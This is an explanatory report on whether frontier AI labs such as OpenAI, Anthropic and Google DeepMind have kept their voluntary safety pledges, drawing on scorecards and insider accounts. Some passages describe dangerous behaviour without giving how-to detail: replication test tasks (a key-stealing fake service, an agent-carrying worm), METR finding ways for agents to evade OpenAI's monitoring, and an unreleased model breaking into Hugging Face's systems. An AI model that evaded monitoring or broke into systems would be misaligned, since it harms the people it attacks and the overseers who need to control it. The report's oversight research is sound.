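# Do frontier AI labs keep their voluntary safety commitments?

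## What the companies promised and what keeping it means

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have made a series of voluntary safety commitments, public promises that no law required and no court enforces as such. The largest labs have done much of the testing and publishing they promised, though some of it came late and outsiders cannot check all of it. Their record is worse on the promise that could hurt their business most, to stop developing or releasing a model they cannot make safe enough. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened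 or dropped this promise.

Governments brokered two of the main sets of promises, one at the White House in July 2023 and the other at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Others come from the companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies that describe how each company tests its models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported a further voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026.

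### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with President Biden's administration (*Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards*, by the law firm WilmerHale, 2023). In September the White House announced that eight more American companies had joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth company in July 2024 (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, by the White House, 2024).

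In the original text, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to:

1. test major new models by having their own staff and outside experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
2. work toward sharing information with governments and one another about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards;
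3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, with which a thief could run a copy) against hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. build watermarks or similar tools so that users can recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits, safety tests and suitable uses, which companies usually call a system card or model card;
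7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these commitments are much easier to hold a company to than others. Anyone can see when a company has released a new model without a report. It is harder to say whether a company has given research enough priority, or how much information it must share to count as having worked toward sharing it.

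The promises about particular models were also narrow in scope. The July text applied them only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Under that wording, a company whose best new model still trailed its rivals' did not have to red-team it or report on it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own previous best. The promises could therefore cover a mid-range model from Cohere, which signed the September version, but not a similar one from Meta, which signed in July.

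The text also contains no deadline, duty to report on progress or penalty. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' commitments.

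### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, ten months after the first White House announcement, the British and South Korean governments obtained more specific promises at the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists seven newcomers: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, MLex (2025) reported, bringing the total to twenty.

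This time each company promised to publish a safety framework by a set deadline, the next summit in Paris. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, gives the date as 10 February 2025. The companies also promised what the framework would contain, according to the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. A company has to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without adequate countermeasures, and explain how it chose them. It has to describe those countermeasures and the process it will follow if a model reaches a threshold. If nothing can keep the risk below the thresholds, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It also promises to tell the public how it is carrying out these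 commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit.

On paper, these promises are far stronger than the White House list, since they include a document whose existence can be checked and a circumstance in which a company must stop. Their weakness is that companies choose their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and decide whether a model has crossed one without needing any outside body to agree.

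The Seoul text also allows the signatories' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve with the science, provided that each company publishes its reasons. Those paragraphs include the promise not to develop or deploy dangerous models. Read literally, the text would allow a company to give up even that promise if it publicly explained why. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the company was particularly glad of the emphasis on refining approaches. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it.

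### How a safety framework works

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first in September of that year and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. Version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023) sorts models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2.

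The threat on this route is autonomous replication, in which a model gathers resources, finds its way around computer systems and survives in the real world while people try to shut it down. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards in place before a model could do this, so it set its capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that calls for those safeguards, at simpler tasks that a model would manage earlier. A model reached the threshold if it passed at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A 10% success rate on a task counted as a pass, because Anthropic thought a developer could probably raise that rate much higher without great difficulty.

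The policy lists five placeholder tasks. In one, the model has to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service that steals customers' access keys. In another, it has to write a worm that carries an AI agent from one badly protected computer to the next. Passing three of the five would have been enough to reach the threshold.

Anthropic promised to test for these abilities every three months and also whenever a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted so that better training methods count as extra computation. Without frequent tests, a model in training might go from harmless to dangerous between two of them. Anthropic also aimed to make the tests trigger early, with a sixfold margin of effective compute before the level it was worried about. A model that narrowly missed the threshold at one test could then grow fourfold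 before the next and still be short of that level. Testers were also supposed to use versions of the model trained to be as helpful as possible, since a refusal can hide an ability.

Once a model reached the threshold, Anthropic could not continue training until its security was good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model's weights, and even a state could do so only at significant expense. No one inside or outside the company could use the model until leading experts had attacked it for many dozens of hours on each dangerous topic and failed to extract anything that would significantly help to cause a catastrophe.

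The last part is the pledge to pause if the required safeguards are not ready. Anthropic would halt training and work out whether the test result was a false alarm. If it was, the company could write better tests, amend the policy and resume training. If the danger was real, training would stay halted until the safeguards existed. If the model had already gone past the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its senior managers would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which suggests it saw the pledge as more than a formality.

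Other companies' frameworks are broadly similar, but some lack elements that others include. Of the twelve that METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine contained capability thresholds and eight contained conditions for halting development. A company can therefore publish a framework without pledging to pause.

### Five ways a promise can turn out

Set against texts like these, a company's conduct can lead to any of five verdicts.

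- Kept: the company did what it promised in time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed frameworks when they promised in Seoul to publish one, as METR noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).
- Late: the company did it after the date it had given. xAI (2025) published a draft framework on 10 February and promised an update within three months, but the xAI (2025) framework that followed bears the date of 20 August.
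- Broken: the time came and the company did not do it. Six Seoul signatories, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among them, had no framework on METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as it stood in December 2025.
- Rewritten before it had to be applied: the company changed the promise before it faced the situation that the promise was for. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.
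- Impossible to check from outside: the company may have done it, but the public evidence does not settle the matter. Wang and colleagues gave eleven of the sixteen White House signatories zero for the security of their model weights, because they found no adequate public documentation.

These verdicts can change. If a company publishes an overdue framework, its verdict moves from broken to late. The zeros for security could change to any score, because the companies never promised to publish proof of how they protect their weights. They also have some reason not to, since a detailed account of a defence can help an attacker. But outsiders can't tell a company that has done nothing about security from one that has done the work and not disclosed it.

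### Complying with a policy after changing it

A company that rewrites a promise can still truthfully report that it fully complies with its policy. For example, if a model passes three of the five tasks in Anthropic's 2023 policy before the stronger safeguards are finished, the policy requires the company to pause. But if the company first raises the threshold from three tasks to five, it can keep training the same model with the same safeguards, and an auditor who checks it against the policy in force will find no violation.

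Companies often revise their safety frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. The introduction to version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Nine months later, the company replaced it with version 3.0, which omitted the pledge to pause. Assessing Anthropic's compliance with its current policy therefore cannot show whether it has kept the promise it made in 2023.

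A company can revise its framework, including by replacing its tests, without breaking its promise. Anthropic reserved the right to amend its policy from the start, with its board's approval and after consulting the trust that helps choose the board. It warned that the five tasks would almost certainly change a good deal, and a company that could never replace a poor test would be stuck with its first guesses about a new technology. But Anthropic also told readers in 2023 to expect mostly incremental updates. The one substantial loosening it described was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development threatened imminent global catastrophe. Someone who relied on that text had good reason to think that the tests would change but the obligation to stop would stay. A company that removes that obligation abandons its promise, even if it follows its own amendment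 procedure and publishes its reasons.

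## What scorecards of public documents show

Most outside attempts to check whether the companies kept their promises rely on published documents and the companies' own statements. In July 2024, a year after the White House announcement, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review published an early one, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection AI replied. The article presents their replies alongside the judgments of outside experts.

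According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found that companies had taken technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research. Heikkilä found less evidence that they were sharing information, rewarding outsiders who reported flaws, or reporting publicly on their models. The University of Michigan School of Information reported that Merve Hickok, who lectures on AI there, saw some good practices in the companies' own products but thought they were "nowhere near where we need them to be in terms of good governance". Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published on the same anniversary, called adherence "patchy".

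These reviews showed roughly where companies had done more and where they had done less, but Heikkilä relied on the companies' own short answers. Nobody had yet checked every signatory against the commitments phrase by phrase.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

In 2025, Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories of the eight White House commitments, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They split the commitments into 30 excerpts of the original wording and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

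Wang and colleagues report an average score of 53% in the results of their conference paper, though the figure is 52% in another version. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta took the next five places, with scores from 80% to 67%. These six companies were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. The other ten companies averaged about 41%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

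The same gap helps explain why red-teaming, which Heikkilä had counted among the successes, averaged only 35% here. The seven original signatories averaged 57% on it, and the nine that joined later averaged 19%. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered every danger on the White House list, and only they received credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

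Watermarking had the highest average score, 92%, but companies that made no audio or image models got full marks by default. Those that did make such models still averaged 84%, so the default marks only partly explain the high score.

The lowest average was for protecting model weights. Anthropic's score on this commitment shows how the rubric works:

- Does the company have security controls specifically for its weights? General good practice in cybersecurity does not count. Anthropic had published a description of such controls, including some that require two people to act together, and got the point.
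- Does it have a programme to detect threats from its own staff? Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned one, which earned a second point.
- Does it limit access to the weights to people who need them for their jobs? The policy described tools for managing access, but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights. Anthropic got no point.

That made two out of three, or 67%. OpenAI also scored 67% but lost a different point. It had described a system that controls access to its weights but had published nothing about detecting insider threats.

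Anthropic's missing point, like the other zeros, means only that the researchers found no public document that met their criterion. It does not mean that any employee could copy Anthropic's models.

The headline result for weight security, an average of 17% with eleven companies at zero, incorrectly counts Palantir as a zero. In the detailed scores, the researchers gave Palantir full marks by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. With that score included, ten companies scored zero and the average was 23%.

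A zero is stronger evidence of a breach on the sixth commitment, public reporting, because the companies promised to publish. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had reported testing their flagship models for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons. But a missing report is not always a breach. For example, the researchers scored Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model outside the narrow scope of the July 2023 text.

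Companies sometimes judged themselves more generously than the rubric allowed. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for information that went beyond what the public could already read. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but had not said that the bounty covered its AI systems. The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that lists its actions beside each commitment, which makes its claims easier to check.

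The rubric was lenient in other places. The researchers credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that worked against that step. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Who published a safety framework

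By December 2025, METR had found safety frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul promise to publish one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, had published nothing. MiniMax and 01.AI had joined only in the month of the deadline, but they still had ten months to publish before METR's count.

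The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, has newer information on two of the six. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework almost sixteen months after the deadline. The institute advised Mistral to publish "a full safety framework", and its reviewers gave the company an F in that area.

The companies also agreed on what their frameworks would contain, so publishing one keeps only part of the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* checks each of the twelve frameworks for nine elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, a schedule for testing, and conditions for halting development or release. METR does not grade the frameworks, so even a vague threshold counts as present.

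Even on that generous test, many frameworks fell short of the Seoul promise to stop. Only six of the twelve, those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, contained capability thresholds, conditions for halting development and conditions for halting release. Cohere's contained none of these. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge two months after METR's count.

xAI's framework, which came more than three months after the date the company had set itself, was also weak. It describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", which does not oblige the company to use them. METR found a condition for halting release in the document, but none for halting development and no schedule for tests. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute had concluded that "no procedure connects threshold breaches to deployment decisions" at xAI. A framework can therefore pass METR's check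 for an element without having a working procedure behind it.

None of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published a framework by December 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published one either, but they never signed in Seoul, so they have not broken a promise. In December 2024 they were among seventeen Chinese companies that signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, which include red-teaming their models.

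There is little public evidence that Chinese AI companies have assessed their models' risks in depth. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. The institute credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and Z.ai with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. The public record may understate what Chinese companies do, because they also work under binding national rules and have less of a tradition of publishing voluntary policies.

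### The AI Safety Index

The summer 2026 edition of the index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Staff of the Future of Life Institute gathered public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not respond.

Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas they knew best. They judged companies against a fixed standard rather than against one another, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get an overall grade. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for four of the six areas, with an added column for the Seoul commitments.

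| Company | Signed in Seoul | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F | D |
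| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | Yes | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was the industry's weakest area. The institute's written summary gives C- as the best grade in this area, but the highest grade in its score table is D+. Since the previous edition in December 2025, overall grades fell from D to F for xAI and DeepSeek and from C+ to C for OpenAI, while Meta's rose from D to D+.

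For safety frameworks the institute used indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management and publishes its own ratings of the frameworks, most recently updated in July 2026. SaferAI's method goes further than METR's list of elements because it assesses how well a company manages risk. It has four parts:

- how systematically the company looks for risks, for example through red-teaming and by working out how an attacker might misuse a model;
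- whether it has turned its tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds that trigger particular responses;
- how well it contains dangerous models, safeguards their release and keeps monitoring them;
- who in the company is responsible for each risk, and who oversees that work independently.

A list of the elements in a safety framework can miss whether anyone could enforce its conditions for stopping against the wishes of management. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have such conditions. But the Future of Life Institute points out that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of senior executives.

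Z.ai and Alibaba received a D- for safety frameworks, although neither had published one. The institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, so the grade measures more than a company's voluntary choices.

Two smaller projects follow the companies between editions of the index. AI Lab Watch, by the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks, and was last updated in September 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, logs changes to companies' policies. Its log can show that a company has quietly rewritten a promise, which a scorecard based only on the latest version would miss.

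### How far to trust the scores

An overall grade in the index is a poor measure of whether a company keeps its promises, because many of the 37 indicators concern things that no company promised. One indicator covers the Seoul commitments directly, but others cover military contracts, performance on safety benchmarks and whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Companies are also judged on whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, against developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

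The Future of Life Institute describes the index as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop AI, not only of whether they keep their promises. It says it included existential safety because the need to plan for extreme risks has become pressing. It chose expert graders for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest. Some are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, and David Krueger has called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". The institute concedes that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments. Because it keeps individual grades confidential, readers cannot see whether the campaigners graded more harshly than the academics.

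Still, the institute's politics probably do not explain the order at the top. Wang and colleagues, researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, used a different method and older evidence and also placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta.

Agreement between the index and other trackers is less reassuring because they share some of their evidence. SaferAI gave the institute its indicators and the evidence behind its ratings, and the institute took much of its information on safety research from AI Lab Watch. The reviewers did their own scoring, but an error or omission in the shared material could affect more than one scorecard.

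All of these assessments also reward disclosure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. They defend this by arguing that the promises were public and prominent, and that companies can reveal more without helping attackers. At least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points for weight security, so the others could probably have said more. The Future of Life Institute left companies' spending on weight security out of its index because they rarely disclose it. Neither scorecard can therefore show whether the weights are safe.

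The scorecards also cannot establish that what a company publishes is true. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports so that every company would face the same test. The institute used press reports, and says investigative journalists revealed practices that companies had not disclosed. But it could not verify individual claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved".

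## What individual cases and insiders show

Scores based on published documents cannot show what a company did once a promise became inconvenient. Particular cases, and accounts from people who worked inside the companies or had access to them, provide better evidence.

### Promises rewritten

The best-documented case is Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. It told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that this promise was perhaps its safety policy's "most notable aspect".

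Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, contains no such promise. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation. Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, but only in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Version 3.1, in April, added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which leaves the decision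 to the company.

The pledge had already been getting weaker. As Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the second version broadened the original exception for extreme emergencies to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model, and two months later it put level 3 safeguards into use.

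In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not regard as binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover some models that only its own staff use, and in them the company explains why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. An outside reviewer has to examine a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted it. Since April, however, the trust that helps choose the board can ask for a review at any time. Anthropic grades its own progress on the roadmap, and by April 2026 it said it had met two goals, launching research projects on unconventional security methods and finishing an internal report on data retention.

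Anthropic's main argument is that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. It says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not establish that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available before such studies finish.

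Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to accept it. In their view, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. They thought it better to drop the pledge openly. But they also expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a pledge to pause would cause a scandal, while a report admitting high risk probably would not. Engadget reported in *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* that Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new reporting but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which safety slips away without any single alarming step.

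Critics call the change a broken promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to abandon it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to act on the old policy, but argues that people had relied on the pledge and that Anthropic benefited from their trust. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, asks in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people judge revisions on their merits. In the LessWrong discussion of that post, he added that he had always expected policies of this kind to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

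The critics are right that Anthropic gave up a promise, even if it had good reasons. The exception in the second version applied only if a rival moved ahead without equivalent safeguards, so it does not cover what Anthropic did. In version 3.0, Anthropic describes a world in which it pauses while less careful developers continue, and concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had also stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. OpenAI kept the central promise of its *Preparedness Framework*, which is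 not to release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" capabilities, the level above, the framework requires safeguards even during development.

In August 2026 OpenAI said that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the highest in its safety framework, and that another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company might change its rules at such a point to escape them, or because they had proved too weak. Only comparing the old and new versions can settle which reason applied here.

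Google DeepMind has loosened its framework in some ways and tightened it in others. Version 2.0, which it dates to February 2025, presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, a year before Anthropic did the same. The latest revision, from April 2026, is stricter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2025, updated 2026) adds a lower set of capability levels, so that the company assesses some risks earlier, and raises the security standard for models that criminals or terrorists could misuse.

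The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Meta, too, had weakened or dropped its promise to stop. A promise not to release dangerous models matters especially for Meta because it has often published its models' weights. It cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and users can train the safeguards out of them. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with published weights to pass the tests that Anthropic's own safeguards had to pass. If Meta applied a similar standard, it would have to keep the weights of its most dangerous models private, while a looser standard would let it take a risk it could not undo.

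### Late reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Google at first explained the omission by calling the release experimental, although the public could already use the model. About three weeks later it published a first version of the card, which the essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* describes as light on details.

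In August 2025 TIME reported that 60 British MPs and peers had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaching its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, among them those made in Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, some of them by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government's testing body.

The charge that Google broke its Seoul commitments is weak, given their wording. Google promised there to tell the public how it was carrying out its commitments, but not to publish a report on each model by the day of its release. The White House commitments fit the complaint better because they call for a report on every significant new model within their scope, though they set no deadline either. Google did publish what it had promised, but weeks after the release. One of the main purposes of such a report is to help people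 decide whether to use the model, and it could not do that in those first weeks.

Anthropic has published a list of its own smaller lapses, which few companies do. In October 2024 it reported finishing one round of tests three days after its three-month limit. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and those in one area had not been designed to show the sixfold safety margin its policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval to six months and removed the fixed margin, which it thought was too precise for the science to support.

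### Access for government testers

In November 2023, at the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the British government announced that leading companies had agreed to let governments test new models before release. The following April, Politico reported that several companies, including OpenAI and Meta, had not given UK AISI that access. This suggests that they failed to honour the Bletchley understanding, but not that they breached the White House or Seoul commitments, which don't require companies to give a government institute their models before release.

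Access then improved. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute, now called CAISI, to allow testing of their models before and after release. Within four months the American and British institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases. More agreements followed in May 2026.

How useful an agreement of this kind is depends on the access it gives testers, including how much time they have. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The White House has not published its August 2026 testing framework, so outsiders cannot check which models the government should receive, how long it has to test them, or what a company must do if the results are bad.

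### What staff and embedded assessors found

OpenAI made one of its most specific promises in July 2023, when it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team responsible, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do".

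The team very probably did not get the computing power it needed, since several people with first-hand knowledge gave similar accounts. These accounts cannot establish how far OpenAI fell short of 20%, because the company never published its total computing power or said how it would count the share. OpenAI could also argue that it had until 2027 to meet the commitment. But it dissolved the team after less than a year and has not shown that other researchers received the remainder.

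Testimony is less useful when nobody wrote the promise down. Ruben Bloom says Anthropic employees gave assurances in 2022 that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Mowshowitz had the same impression, but says Anthropic may never strictly have promised it. The New York Times reported in September 2026 on staff warnings that were ignored. Such reporting is evidence of how decisions were made, but a company can reject a warning, even foolishly, without breaking a promise.

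Outside assessors working inside a company can check more than former employees can report from memory. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

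This access has already produced findings that no scorecard could have. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR described a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to watch its AI agents. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that when the work began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

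In its new policy, Anthropic promised to make its Risk Reports "direct, candid, and informative". In November 2026 METR concluded that the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the difference. The public cannot check all of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The finding shows that the report was wrong on an important point, but not that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

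Days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Under its 2025 policy, in force until the February rewrite, Anthropic would have needed security against theft by states before it trained or deployed a model able to accelerate AI progress dramatically. That rule might not have stopped the company at once, because it was relying on a forecast. Under the current policy, crossing the threshold leads to security research, closer monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development and outside review of its Risk Reports, but does not by itself require the company to stop.

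### Promises kept at a cost

Anthropic strengthened its safeguards when its earlier policy called for it. In May 2025 it activated its level 3 protections, including automated filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It did so as a precaution, without being sure that a model had crossed the threshold. The company had expected the security standard alone to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees, though it later described the overall cost as reasonable.

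Anthropic also narrowed that standard in the same month. From 14 May, the security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, including employees with standing access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the filters rather than from a few employees stealing the model. The reason is plausible, but Anthropic still met a lower standard than the one it had set two months earlier.

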